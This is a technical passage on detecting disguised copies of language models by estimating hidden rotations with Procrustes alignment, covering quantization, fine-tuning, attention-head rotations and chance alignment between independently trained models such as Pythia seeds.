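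The effect of rounding on other fingerprints depends heavily on what they measure. Chen and colleagues quantized Qwen2.5-7B and compared the overall size of its weights from layer to layer. The similarity to the original stayed at 1.000 at 8 and 4 bits. They also compared the 256 strongest singular directions of each layer matrix, scoring only the three worst-aligned directions in the three worst layers. This score fell to 0.947 at 8 bits and 0.357 at 4 bits. For the MLP's output matrices it was 0.048.

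The Procrustes estimate can still be accurate when this score is low. If the 256th and 257th singular values are nearly equal, a small error can swap their directions, which lowers the score because one direction is no longer in the set. Procrustes alignment with known pairs doesn't need to distinguish between such directions.

Fingerprints based on a model's choice of token can be even more fragile. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (2026) studies one that records which token a model moves to from a repeated one, and reports that its score fell to 0.0098 under 4-bit rounding. Reading the weights in bfloat16 instead of 32-bit precision changed the result for 2% of tokens in one model and 80% in another. A tiny error can change which of two close candidates the model chooses, whereas R̂ averages over hundreds of millions of entries. CKA also averages over many numbers, and *From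 Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that REEF's similarity scores stay relatively high after GPTQ quantization.

### Why rotating back does not restore the original numbers

If someone rotates a table and then rounds it, even the exact inverse rotation recovers neither the original numbers nor their rounded versions, because it spreads each rounding error over all coordinates. An investigator who looks for identical entries will therefore find almost none. The expected cosine similarity with the original is about 0.987 at 4 bits and 0.99996 at 8 bits.

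As a stricter check, the investigator can work in the other direction, rotating held-out rows of the reference table with R̂, rounding them with the step sizes stored in the examined model's file, and comparing the resulting integers with those in the file. If the examined table is a rotated and rounded copy with no further changes, about 97% of the integers should agree for d = 4,096 and 128,256 evenly spread rows. The other 3% come from values so close to a rounding boundary that the small error in R̂ moves them across it. The agreement rate is the same for 4 and 8 bits because a smaller step also makes R̂ more accurate. Two unrelated Gaussian tables would agree on about 16% of their 4-bit integers.

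If someone instead rounds the model, then rotates it and saves the result in 16-bit precision, rotating it back with an accurate R̂ gives entries that cluster around the original grid points. The investigator should compare these entries with a rounded version of the reference model.

### When a dense rotation is innocent

Quantization tools fold dense rotations into the weights, so finding one in a released model does not prove an intent to hide anything. Meta, for example, openly names the original models and the method behind its rotated versions. A rotated model is still derived from the original, even when the rotation has a harmless purpose.

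Rotation is a well-known step in quantization, but many models are quantized without it. Jokar reports that the leading 4-bit mixture-of-experts models of 2025 and 2026, which use only some of their MLP blocks for each token, were quantized without rotating or rescaling the weights first. Other developers have released official models with SpinQuant rotations or with AWQ, which only rescales coordinates.

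The benefit of rotation also depends on the number format, and is greatest on evenly spaced integer grids. MXFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format in which each block of values shares a power-of-two scale. Jokar finds that a fixed rotation of all coordinates makes MXFP4 results much worse, whereas rotations within each block help. A dense rotation of the whole residual stream is therefore harder to explain as a quantization step in an MXFP4 model. It also has no obvious benefit in a 16-bit release, although a developer may have rotated the model and saved it before rounding.

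The recovered rotation may point to a particular tool. With a trace loss of 0.0002, the typical error in an entry of R̂ is about 2% of the entry's typical size. A Hadamard matrix would be easy to recognise, since all its entries have the same absolute value, while those of a Haar-random rotation vary widely. The investigator could round each entry to +1/√d or −1/√d and recover the matrix exactly. Learned rotations may show a similar pattern, since *ReSpinQuant* (2026) found that the rotations it trained stayed close to the Hadamard matrices from which they started. A concealer can also use a Hadamard matrix, so the pattern suggests which software someone used but doesn't show whether they used it for concealment.

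## Models trained further before being rotated

A concealer who wants a copy to produce different outputs will train it further before rotating it. In E' = E R + N, as before, N is now the change from the extra training. Unlike random noise, this change depends on the training data. Some rows and layers change much more than others, and their changes can be correlated, so using more rows may not average them out.

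A rotation applied after fine-tuning doesn't affect how accurately the method recovers it, so anyone can test the method on a public model and its fine-tuned version, without rotating either, by computing tr(R̂)/d from the two embedding tables. One can also estimate accuracy roughly from measurements of how far weights move in training, using the error formula to convert them into an expected loss of trace.

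### How far the weights move

Ordinary fine-tuning barely moves the embedding rows. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) compared a 1-billion-parameter model before and after fine-tuning it to call software tools. Rows of ordinary tokens had a mean cosine similarity of 0.99997 with their earlier versions, which corresponds to a change of about 0.8% of a row's length. *ToolSense* (2026) reports a change of 0.15% for ordinary tokens in a setup that froze the rest of the model. Tokens added for the task moved 22.9 times as far, but an investigator would leave those out because they have no counterpart in the original vocabulary.

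The changes are small partly because an input embedding row receives a gradient only when its token occurs in the training batch. (If the model also uses the table for its output, every row receives some gradient at every step.) Rounding also contributes because, as *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* points out, a bfloat16 weight stays the same if the update is less than half the gap to the next representable number.

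It is hard to guess which tokens' rows changed little during the further training. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) trained GPT-2 for 600,000 more steps with a different objective and found that the rows for common function words and years hardly moved, while those for punctuation and rare symbols moved a lot. Instead of guessing, the investigator can fit the rotation once, measure how far each token's row remains from its counterpart in the other model, and fit again with less weight on the rows that match badly.

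Continued pretraining, which trains a model on large amounts of new text, changes the weights more. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on 200,000 Tibetan texts and found the largest weight changes in the embedding table and output matrix. The paper reports absolute distances, which tend to be larger for larger matrices and can't be used in the error formula.

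Wang (2026) measured relative weight changes in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, but only in the transformer blocks. For eight pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the average change ranged from 0.6% of the weights' size in Mistral 7B to 15.6% in Llama 3.2 1B. Qwen2.5's Coder and Math models, which went through continued pretraining, had cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their base models. Some of the relative distances listed for these models are too small to be consistent with the cosines, probably because of a different normalisation, so the cosines are safer to use. A cosine of c corresponds to noise of √(1/c² − 1) times the signal.

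The next table shows what changes of these sizes would do to an embedding table with d = 4,096 and 128,000 evenly spread rows. "Loss if random" comes from the error formula, and "maximum loss" comes from the simple bound that holds for any pattern of errors.

| Measured change | Noise relative to signal | Loss if random | Maximum loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tokens, *ToolSense* | 0.0015 | 0.00000002 | 0.000005 |
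| Ordinary tokens, *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* | 0.008 | 0.0000005 | 0.0001 |
| Blocks of Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.006 | 0.0000003 | 0.00007 |
| Blocks of Llama 3.2 1B, instruction-tuned | 0.16 | 0.0002 | 0.05 |
| Blocks of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 1.2 | 0.01 | no useful limit |

If embedding rows move no further than the blocks do, ordinary fine-tuning can't prevent Procrustes alignment from recovering the rotation, whatever pattern the weight changes follow. After heavy continued pretraining, the bound no longer guarantees recovery, and the result depends on whether the changes themselves include a rotation.

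### Whether training itself rotates a model

Zhang and Goldstein argue that training should add almost no rotation, because rotating the model doesn't change the loss and the gradient therefore never points in that direction. In terms of the Procrustes problem, the argument goes as follows:

1. Stack E and all the other matrices that touch the residual stream into one tall matrix T with rows of length d (transposing the matrices that read from it). Rotating the model replaces T by T R.
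2. A tiny rotation changes T by TΩ, where Ωᵀ = −Ω. Since the loss stays the same, the gradient g must be perpendicular to TΩ for every such Ω. This is true only if Tᵀg is a symmetric matrix.
3. After a gradient step of size h, the weights are T − h g. The cross-product matrix of the old and new weights is M = TᵀT − h Tᵀg, which is also symmetric.
4. If the step is small and T has full rank, M is positive definite, and the polar factor of such a matrix is I. The Procrustes fit finds no rotation at all.

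The argument has several gaps. It covers only the stack as a whole, so the embedding table could still rotate one way while the layers rotate the other. It compares each step only with the weights just before it, so small rotations could build up over many steps. Adam breaks the symmetry by scaling each coordinate separately, and the learned gains in most released models break it too. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge the problem with Adam but report that their method still gives very strong results for models trained with AdamW on trillions of additional tokens.

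Some structured changes cause no alignment error. *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B on a set of commonsense questions and found that this mainly amplified the largest singular values of the weight matrices it examined. Suppose training changes W = A S Bᵀ to W' = A S' Bᵀ, with larger singular values but the same singular directions. Then W W'ᵀ = A S S' Aᵀ is symmetric, and Procrustes alignment again finds no rotation, however strong the amplification.

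Singular directions can also change without much effect on the estimate. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, compared the output matrices of base and instruction-tuned models. Gemma-2-2B's leading directions barely changed, but several of Qwen2.5-1.5B's changed from brackets and punctuation to words in Turkish, Korean and English. Qwen's largest singular value is 135, but the next 19 are close together, between 14 and 23, so even a small change in the weights can mix their directions. Such mixing matters only if the concealer has also shuffled the vocabulary, in which case even light fine-tuning could spoil the matching of eigenvectors.

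Reinforcement learning often leaves most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that it changed as little as 5% of the parameters in some models, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed far more. A dense rotation hides this pattern because it changes practically every weight. If the investigator reverses the rotation accurately, most weights should again match the original model's to within rounding error.

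### Rotations inside attention heads

The concealer can also rotate the vectors inside each attention head. Attention uses queries and keys only through their dot products, so multiplying both by the same orthogonal matrix changes nothing. For the query and key matrices of block b, the full disguise is

W_Q' = Rᵀ W_Q O_b and W_K' = Rᵀ W_K O_b

where R is the same in every block, and O_b consists of a separate rotation for each head. The concealer can likewise multiply a head's value matrix W_V by any invertible matrix and undo this in the head's output matrix W_O.

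Most recent models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of coordinates in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position. O_b must commute with these rotations, so Yukhimchuk and colleagues allow it to rotate coordinates only within the same pairs. This leaves a head of 64 coordinates with 32 free angles instead of 2,016. If the model also normalises its queries and keys, Zhang and Goldstein allow only sign flips.

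Once the investigator has estimated R from the embedding table, finding O_b is an ordinary Procrustes problem between R̂ᵀW_Q and W_Q'. Zhang and Goldstein solve it separately for each block. They can't guarantee that this works for the values, because the hidden matrix there need not be orthogonal, but the investigator can compare the products W_V W_O, in which that matrix cancels. If the concealer has shuffled the heads, the investigator must also match them. When Wang shuffled the heads in one block of each of three models, the cosine similarity of the attention weights fell from over 0.999 to between 0.07 and 0.15. Zhang and Goldstein say such changes inside the heads are rare in practice.

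### Recovering the rotation from the layers alone

Without the embedding table, R and O_b are both unknown. The server in Yukhimchuk and colleagues' privacy scheme has the rotated layers but not the client's fine-tuned embedding table, so the researchers tried two ways of finding R from the query and key matrices.

The alternating method looks for the R and O_b that minimise

‖Rᵀ W_Q O_b − W_Q'‖² + ‖Rᵀ W_K O_b − W_K'‖²

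If only W_Q were involved and O_b could be any orthogonal matrix, matching the singular vectors of W_Q and W_Q' would solve the problem. But each pair of singular vectors can flip its sign, so 2^d different rotations would fit equally well. Including W_K helps to settle the signs, but the combined problem has no closed-form solution. The researchers therefore hold one unknown fixed while solving for the other:

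1. Start with R = I and O_b = I.
2. Hold R fixed and set O_b to the polar factor of W_QᵀR W_Q' + W_KᵀR W_K'.
3. Hold O_b fixed and set R to the polar factor of W_Q O_b W_Q'ᵀ + W_K O_b W_K'ᵀ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, in their experiments 1,000 times.

No step makes the fit worse, but the process can get stuck at a poor solution, and the identity is a bad starting guess for a random rotation. All blocks share R, so step 3 could add up the products from all of them. Yukhimchuk and colleagues instead used only one block at a time, reasoning that each block has its own O_b. Their step 2 also ignores the division into heads. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 heads of 64 coordinates, using that division would reduce the free parameters of O_b from 294,528 to 24,192.

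The Gram-based method removes O_b altogether by multiplying the query and key matrices. With G_b = W_Q W_Kᵀ,

G_b' = Rᵀ W_Q O_b O_bᵀ W_Kᵀ R = Rᵀ G_b R

Every block gives an equation for the same unknown R, and the researchers minimise the sum of ‖Rᵀ G_b R − G_b'‖² over all blocks. R appears twice in each term, so the polar factor no longer gives the answer, and they use 2,500 steps of gradient descent that keep R orthogonal.

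This search is unnecessary for an exact copy, because the eigenvector method for shuffled vocabularies also works on G_b + G_bᵀ. Further training disturbs the eigenvectors, so a numerical search over all blocks is more robust.

An investigator could also add equations that neither attack uses. The products W_in W_inᵀ and W_V W_O each give one equation per block. If the heads are in their original order, each head gives its own query-key equation, so GPT-2 Small has 144 of these equations instead of 12.

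### The experiment on fine-tuned models

Yukhimchuk and colleagues tested both methods on GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large and on Llama 3.2 1B. They gave each normalization layer a single gain for all coordinates so that dense rotations leave the outputs unchanged. They fine-tuned the models on PubMed medical abstracts for five epochs. The learning rate was 0.001, more than three times the peak rate of their own pretraining runs and 20 times the rate in the Tibetan study. They say they had to change the weights this much to weaken the attacks.

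To measure success, they used the estimated rotation to rotate the client's token vectors back, then searched for the nearest rows to each one in the public embedding table. The next table shows the percentage of the time that the correct token was among the 10 or 100 nearest. The "unrotated" columns give results for the same search on fine-tuned models without any rotation.

| Model | Unrotated, top 10 | Alternating, top 10 | Gram, top 10 | Unrotated, top 100 | Alternating, top 100 | Gram, top 100 |
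| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 35.8 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 39.3 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 44.8 | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 38.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.8 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

These results come from the checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity. Both methods did better earlier in fine-tuning. As fine-tuning continued, the alternating method collapsed quickly, while the Gram-based method declined more slowly.

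The Gram-based method's final accuracy on GPT-2 Medium was 5.5%, whereas guessing 100 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens at random would succeed only 0.2% of the time. The researchers still call the final accuracy near-random. The difference may not mean much, because each run used only 128 sampled tokens and common tokens may be easier to get right.

The "unrotated" columns show how extreme the fine-tuning was. Even without a rotation, the search missed the correct token in Llama 3.2 1B more than 80% of the time. If the rows had moved by less than 1%, as in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open*, it would have found nearly every token. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about copies that have had only ordinary fine-tuning. Yukhimchuk and colleagues report the fine-tuned models' perplexity only on PubMed, so it is unclear whether the models kept enough general ability to be useful to someone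 passing off a copy as a new model.

Recovering tokens is also a stricter test than detecting that two models share an origin. If the embedding rows are evenly spread, an estimated rotation for GPT-2 Small with a normalised trace of 0.05 would put the correct token in the top ten only about 1.5% of the time. Yet its unnormalised trace would be 38, compared with about 1 for an unrelated rotation. The researchers knew the true R, so they could have computed this trace, but they report only token recovery.

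An investigator doesn't know R, so they would find such a weak estimate harder to confirm. On a block left out of the fit, the similarity between R̂ᵀG_bR̂ and G_b' would be roughly 0.05² = 0.0025, only about twice the typical size of a chance value, so the investigator would need to combine many blocks to confirm the link.

### What changes when the investigator has all the weights

An investigator who has the complete copy also has its embedding table, so each token gives a pair of matching rows, which the server lacked. GPT-2 Small's table has 50,257 rows and 768 dimensions. Even if training had added random changes three times as large as the original rows, the error formula would predict a trace loss of only 0.03. The real changes were not random, so this prediction may not hold. Aligning the original and fine-tuned tables from this experiment and computing tr(R̂)/d would test it.

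Even a rough estimate R̂ from the embedding table would be a better starting point for the alternating method on the layers than the identity. The investigator could start from R̂, pool all the blocks in step 3, and check the result on the MLP matrices. The layers must still be similar enough to the original's for the method to improve the estimate.

If the copy's embedding table is missing, activations on known text can replace it, though Yukhimchuk and colleagues did not test such an attack. Recovering the rotation for GPT-2 Small takes at least 768 independent activations. It would take many more after heavy fine-tuning, because the copy's activations would no longer be exact rotations of the original's.

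## Independently trained models: why a good fit does not prove copying

Zhu and colleagues tried to undo a hidden rotation by using least squares to find the rotation that best maps a weight matrix of one model onto the corresponding matrix of another. They concluded that the method was unreliable because it also aligned independently trained models, whether they used weights or activations.

They describe this in a single paragraph at the end of an appendix, without saying which matrices they fitted, how close the fits were, or whether they tested any fit on held-out data.

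Two independently trained models can align well because the fit is overfitted, or because the models learned from similar text and really do resemble each other. Checking the fit on held-out rows exposes overfitting, but distinguishing this resemblance from copying requires a further test on the layer weights.

### How well a rotation fits unrelated tables

Suppose E and E' each have n rows of d independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation 1. The similarity that the best rotation produces by chance follows from the singular values of M = EᵀE':

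1. After the fit, the cosine similarity between E R̂ and E' is (s₁ + … + s_d)/(‖E‖ ‖E'‖), because the sum of the singular values is the largest value that tr(RᵀM) can take.
2. Each entry of M adds up n products of unrelated numbers, so it has mean 0 and standard deviation √n. If n is much larger than d, M behaves like √n times a d-by-d table of standard Gaussian numbers.
3. The singular values of such a Gaussian table lie between 0 and about 2√d, and their average is 8/(3π) · √d ≈ 0.85 √d.
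4. The d singular values of M therefore add up to about 0.85 d √(nd).
5. ‖E‖ and ‖E'‖ are each about √(nd), so the cosine similarity is about 0.85 √(d/n).

The factor 0.85 falls slightly as n approaches d. When n ≤ d, the same kind of calculation gives 1 − n/(4d) for large tables. The table below applies these results to d = 4,096. The query and MLP matrices have the shapes of Llama 2 7B, the architecture that Zhu and colleagues used for most of their tests.

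| Vectors used in the fit | Number of vectors | Cosine similarity by chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A short text | 1,024 | 0.94 |
| Query matrix of one attention block | 4,096 | 0.75 |
| Input matrix of one MLP block | 11,008 | 0.50 |
| Embedding table of Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 0.30 |
| Embedding table of Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 0.15 |

If Zhu and colleagues fitted single layer matrices, they would have seen strong alignment between any two models, related or not. Their formula also puts the rotation on the left of the weight matrix. In their notation, an MLP input matrix has one row per neuron, so this rotation would mix neurons instead of residual-stream coordinates. The rotation would have 11,008 dimensions and only 4,096 pairs to fit, and the similarity expected by chance would be 0.91.

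An ordinary least-squares fit, which doesn't force the result to be a rotation, would be even weaker evidence of copying. For two square, invertible weight matrices X and Y, the matrix Y X⁻¹ maps X onto Y exactly, even if the two models are unrelated.

### Held-out rows remove the chance fit

On held-out rows, the similarity between unrelated centred tables drops to about 0. With d = 4,096 and 3,200 held-out rows (a tenth of the Llama 2 vocabulary), the similarity's typical size is 1/√(3,200 · 4,096) ≈ 0.0003, compared with 0.30 on the rows used for the fit.

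Similarity measures that don't fit a rotation, such as linear CKA, also need a correction for chance. For two unrelated Gaussian tables with n rows and d dimensions, linear CKA is about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when n = d. A CKA score means little unless the investigator also computes it after shuffling the rows of one table.

Activations from two independently trained models can pass a held-out test for a trivial reason unless the investigator first removes the dominant direction. The models often have their largest activation vectors at the same positions, such as the start of each text, so a rotation that maps only the dominant direction correctly also fits activations on new text. This may be part of why Zhu and colleagues could align activations too.

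### Similarity that survives a held-out test

Even with these precautions, independent models can align on held-out data. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) fitted an orthogonal map between the word vectors of GPT-2 and those of a small model trained only on French, with roughly 90 million tokens. The fit used 194 French-English translation pairs. On 48 other pairs, the nearest English word to a mapped French word was the correct translation 69% of the time, with an uncertainty of about 9 percentage points. That is at least ten times the chance rate.

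These two models share no weights, training text or language. The 194 pairs also left most of the rotation undetermined, since even the smallest GPT-2 has 768 dimensions. The result depended on how well the models had learned. An English model with the same architecture as the French one had trained on 71 times as many tokens but failed to learn English grammar, and it reached only 25%.

*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern for larger models. It compares five separately developed models of about a billion parameters, one each for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The CKA between their last layers ranged from 0.61 to 0.84 on matched texts, compared with 0.12 to 0.25 on what were apparently mismatched texts. In a family of smaller models, the similarity rose steadily as the training data grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes.

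A threshold that separates copies from independent models today may therefore be too low for better-trained models, but it is unclear how far this trend goes. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) cites a study by Gröger and colleagues that corrected for model width and the choice of layers. After that correction, similarity in the overall layout of the vectors barely grew with model size, but similarity among close neighbours still grew.

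*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) fitted a linear map plus a constant shift from the final activations of Qwen2.5-7B to those of Llama 3 8B, then passed the mapped activations to Llama's output matrix. This combination answered 70% of 100 MMLU questions correctly, compared with 70% for Qwen alone and 58% for Llama alone. The reverse combination, Llama's activations with Qwen's output matrix, scored 58%. A separate comparison in the same paper gives lower scores for the two combinations, 68% and 48%.

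Two independent models can still show a good fit when an investigator tests the map on documents, or even a whole type of document, that weren't used to fit it. Gorbett and Jana fitted a linear map from OpenAI's embeddings to Google's Gemini embeddings, using only general text such as Wikipedia and film reviews. They then tested it with a news classifier that worked on Gemini embeddings. The classifier sorted 92.1% of stories correctly with Gemini's own embeddings and 85.9% with the mapped OpenAI embeddings. Guessing would score 25%.

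Unlike rotations, these maps can stretch and shear. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B also have different hidden dimensions, so no square rotation could link them. Gorbett and Jana cite a theorem that gives one reason to expect such maps. In a broad class of models, any two trained on the same data with the same architecture and objective end up with representations that differ only by an invertible matrix, which is not guaranteed to be orthogonal.

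### Whether only the last layers are alike

Gorbett and Jana's experiment doesn't support treating any good fit in the middle layers as a sign of copying. An investigator could do so if independent models were compatible only in the last one or two layers, as Gorbett and Jana conclude.

They fitted separate maps at a quarter, half and three quarters of the models' depth, and accuracy fell to 0% at all three. According to their description, they then decoded the mapped vectors through the target model's output matrix, which works on final-layer vectors. Llama's own layer 8 vectors would probably also produce nonsense if they were decoded without passing through the remaining 24 layers. The failure may therefore come from the decoding step rather than the map.

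The paper also reports that the maps fitted the training pairs to machine precision at every depth. With about 1.55 million pairs and at most 4,096 input dimensions, no linear map between two different models could do that. The reported error is more likely the solver's numerical error, so the paper does not establish how well the maps fit the middle layers.

Wu and Khosla suggest a better way to tell independent models apart. They measured the distance between every pair of sentences in each of 16 models, then correlated the rankings of those distances across models. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among the closest neighbours (0.5% of the sample). Part of this drop is probably statistical, because distances between close neighbours differ so little that small disagreements change their order.

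Rotation preserves small distances as exactly as large ones, so an investigator can check for a rotated copy by comparing neighbours, without estimating R. This requires cosine or Euclidean distance, since the distance that Wu and Khosla used changes slightly under rotation. When all the sentences had the same grammatical form but different content, the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.33, and Procrustes fits also scored lowest on these sentences. Using such text would make independent models look less alike without affecting the perfect match of an exact copy.

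### Nine Pythia models from different seeds

The most direct evidence on rotations between independently trained models comes from McCann's experiment, which compared nine public versions of Pythia-70m (d = 512) trained from different random seeds.

McCann measured similarity with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder has an encoder that turns each activation vector into a list of features, and a decoder that rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of one direction per active feature. An explained variance of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, 0 means it is no better than always predicting the average vector, and a negative value means it is worse.

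An autoencoder trained on the first model did poorly on the other eight. Across seven points in the residual stream, its explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75, and it was negative at every point from the third layer onward. Fitting a separate Procrustes rotation for each pair of models at each point raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

Overfitting can't explain much of this fit. McCann used 65,536 text positions for the autoencoders, or 128 per dimension. If the Procrustes fit used the same positions, aligning unrelated Gaussian vectors would give a cosine similarity of only about 0.075.

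But explained variance is a weak test of whether the two models represent the same things. In a smaller experiment, McCann gave the autoencoder random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and it still explained 94–98% of their variance. High explained variance therefore doesn't show that the individual vectors correspond.

A comparison of individual features is more informative. McCann measured how strongly each feature responded at each position in one model, then correlated this with its response at the same positions in another. Applying the rotation raised the average correlation from between 0.01 and 0.08 to between 0.25 and 0.44. With the rotation, 15–51% of features, depending on the layer, had a correlation above 0.5. The similarity is real but far from complete, so McCann's conclusion that these models compute the same function up to a rotation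 is too strong.

One reported result also fits poorly with the idea that a random rotation separates the models. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each model and found that their decoder directions matched closely without any rotation, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91–0.93. A random rotation would have separated these directions too, and the best match among 4,096 features would typically be below 0.2. The close match may have arisen because all the autoencoders started from the same random numbers and their decoders moved little in training.

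### A random rotation is not evidence of a shared function

McCann also studied the rotations themselves. The average distance ‖R̂ − I‖ was 31.99, while a Haar-random rotation is expected to have a distance of √(2 · 512) = 32.00. Since

‖R̂ − I‖² = 2(d − tr R̂)

a distance of 31.99 corresponds to a trace of about 0.3 and a normalised trace of 0.0006. Nor was R̂ close to a reordering of the coordinates, as even the nearest one was 29.6 away.

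The eigenvalues of R̂ also looked random. They lie on the unit circle in the complex plane, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no difference between their angles and those of Haar-random rotations (p ≈ 1.000). But the test is too easy to pass here because it assumes independent samples, and the eigenvalues of a single rotation repel each other, so they are spaced more evenly than independent points would be. Even a matrix that shifts every coordinate by one place, with the last wrapping around to the first, would pass, because its eigenvalue angles are exactly evenly spaced.

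It is nevertheless plausible that these rotations are random. But two tables with nothing in common give the same result, as Zhang and Goldstein prove for a Gaussian table E' and any fixed table E of full rank:

1. If Q is orthogonal, the polar factor of Q X is Q times the polar factor of X.
2. Multiplying every row of a Gaussian table by an orthogonal matrix doesn't change the table's distribution, so Q E'ᵀE has the same distribution as E'ᵀE.
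3. The polar factor of E'ᵀE therefore has the same distribution before and after multiplication by any Q. Only a Haar-random matrix has this property.

The argument extends to trained models if their initial weights are Gaussian and training treats all directions alike. Rotating the initial weights would then rotate the finished model, so every orientation would be equally likely. R̂ would be Haar-random whether the two models had learned the same features or different ones.

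A copy disguised with a Haar-random rotation would also give a Haar-random R̂, so the investigator can't use that randomness to tell apart noise, independent models that learned similar things, and a disguised copy. R̂ alone is evidence of common origin only if it is recognisable, such as when it is close to the identity or to a reordering of the coordinates.

### The weights of independent models still differ

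Independently trained models can have similar activations after a rotation even when their weights differ widely. McCann tested this on two-layer transformers with d = 64 and 104,448 parameters, trained to check whether brackets match. Five of them shared frozen input and output weights, so only the layers in between could differ.

For each pair, McCann searched for the combination of residual-stream rotation, head order, rotations inside heads, neuron order and neuron scaling that brought the weights closest together. The mean squared difference in the worst-matching matrix was still between 0.26 and 0.30, while the threshold for a match, set in advance, was 0.001. Yet in the same models, a Procrustes rotation of the activations raised the autoencoder's explained variance to 0.976–0.990.

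The internal parts also differed in function. McCann disabled heads and MLP blocks one at a time and measured how much worse the output became. The effects in one model correlated with those in its aligned counterpart at only 0.52 to 0.69. For an exact copy, the right alignment would bring the weight difference to zero and this correlation to 1.

Five more tiny models had entirely separate weights. Their worst-matching matrices differed by 6.8 to 8.6, mostly because of the output matrices, but their activations aligned just as well as before.

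It is unclear how much of the weight mismatch a better search could remove. McCann also tried to minimise the weight and activation differences together, but every run ended with a rotation that was worse on both measures than the one found from the weights alone. That earlier rotation would have had a lower combined score, so the search must have failed to find the best rotation. McCann did not measure the weight mismatch in the Pythia models.

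Zhang and Goldstein tested larger models and separated the effect of the starting weights from that of the training data. They trained four models of 291 million parameters with the Qwen3 architecture, using two random seeds and two datasets. One dataset had 12.05 billion tokens of general web text, and the other had 4.61 billion tokens of mathematical text. They computed the polar factor for the embedding tables of each pair of models.

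| Pair | Polar factor of the embedding tables |
| --- | --- |
| Same seed, different data | Clear diagonal, close to the identity |
| Different seeds, same data | No significant pattern |
| Different seeds, different data | No significant pattern |

Models initialized from the same seed still had detectably related weights after training on very different text. Models that shared only training data showed no such relation in their embedding tables, but the polar factors of their attention heads did show block patterns, which Zhang and Goldstein attribute to similar attention features.

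This result is compatible with McCann's. Zhang and Goldstein looked for an R̂ close to the identity or a reordering, while McCann measured how well R̂ aligned the activations. R̂ can look random and still align two models from different seeds fairly well. Zhang and Goldstein did not report how well R̂ aligned held-out rows. They also didn't rotate any of the four models, and a dense rotation would have erased the diagonal between models with the same seed.

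### How far the coordinates drift during training

McCann found that a model's coordinates also change during a single training run. This seems to contradict Zhang and Goldstein's argument that training should add almost no rotation. McCann compared the first Pythia model at step 3,000, about 2% of the way through training, with the same model at step 143,000. At the layer tested, the autoencoder from one checkpoint had an explained variance of −0.86 on the other, and the Procrustes rotation raised this to 0.73.

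The distance from the identity was 16.81, about half the distance between models from different seeds. Half the distance sounds like a large drift, but the trace gives a different impression:

tr R̂ = 512 − 16.81²/2 ≈ 371

The normalised trace is 0.72, so a typical direction has turned by about 44 degrees. Before normalisation the trace is 371, whereas for unrelated models its absolute value would be about 1. The coordinates had changed enough to break the autoencoder, but they still clearly belonged to the same run. This is one pair of checkpoints at one layer of one small model, so the drift could be quite different elsewhere.

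Part of the distance may come from estimation error rather than drift. R̂ is poorly determined in directions where the activations have little variance, and errors there lower the trace even if the coordinates have not changed. The tiny bracket models show how large this effect can be. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000, the distance was 10.4 at the input and about 3 at the late layers. McCann concludes that most of the drift happens at the input.

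A simpler explanation is that the input activations cover too few directions. They combine nine kinds of token with a six-dimensional position signal, so they span at most 15 of the 64 dimensions, and the fitted rotation is arbitrary in the remaining 49 or more. Even if the input vectors had not moved, the distance would be about √(2 · 49) ≈ 9.9, close to the measured 10.4. At the late layers, a distance of 3 corresponds to a normalised trace of 0.93.

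### Testing the rotation on unused matrices

The best way to tell a disguised copy from an independent model is to rotate its layers back and compare them with the reference model's. If the models were trained independently, there is no reason to expect a match in weights that weren't used to fit the rotation.

These comparisons also have chance levels. If the investigator compares the weights entry by entry, unrelated layers score about 0. If the neurons may be out of order and the investigator pairs each one with its most similar counterpart, even random weights show some similarity. With the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, the best match among 11,008 unrelated neurons typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.06.

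Comparing W_in W_inᵀ removes the need to match neurons, but unrelated models score much higher by chance. If the weights are random, this matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, so the cosine similarity between two unrelated matrices is about m/(m + d) for m neurons and model width d. For an MLP block of Llama 2 7B, that is 0.73. The investigator should first subtract the mean of each matrix's diagonal from its diagonal entries, which lowers the similarity for unrelated Gaussian weights to about 0.

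Trained layers can still score above these levels because independent models may favour similar directions or learn some similar neurons. The best control is to run the whole procedure on models known to be independent and similar to the suspect in size, architecture and training data. A layer similarity far above that of every control is strong evidence of copying, but a good fit on the embeddings is not enough if the layer similarity falls within the controls' range.

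Activations allow a similar check, because a rotation estimated at one layer of a copy should work at all the others. McCann fitted a new rotation at each point and did not report whether the rotations for one pair of models agreed. The rotations might partly agree even for independent models, because each layer only adds to the vector it receives.

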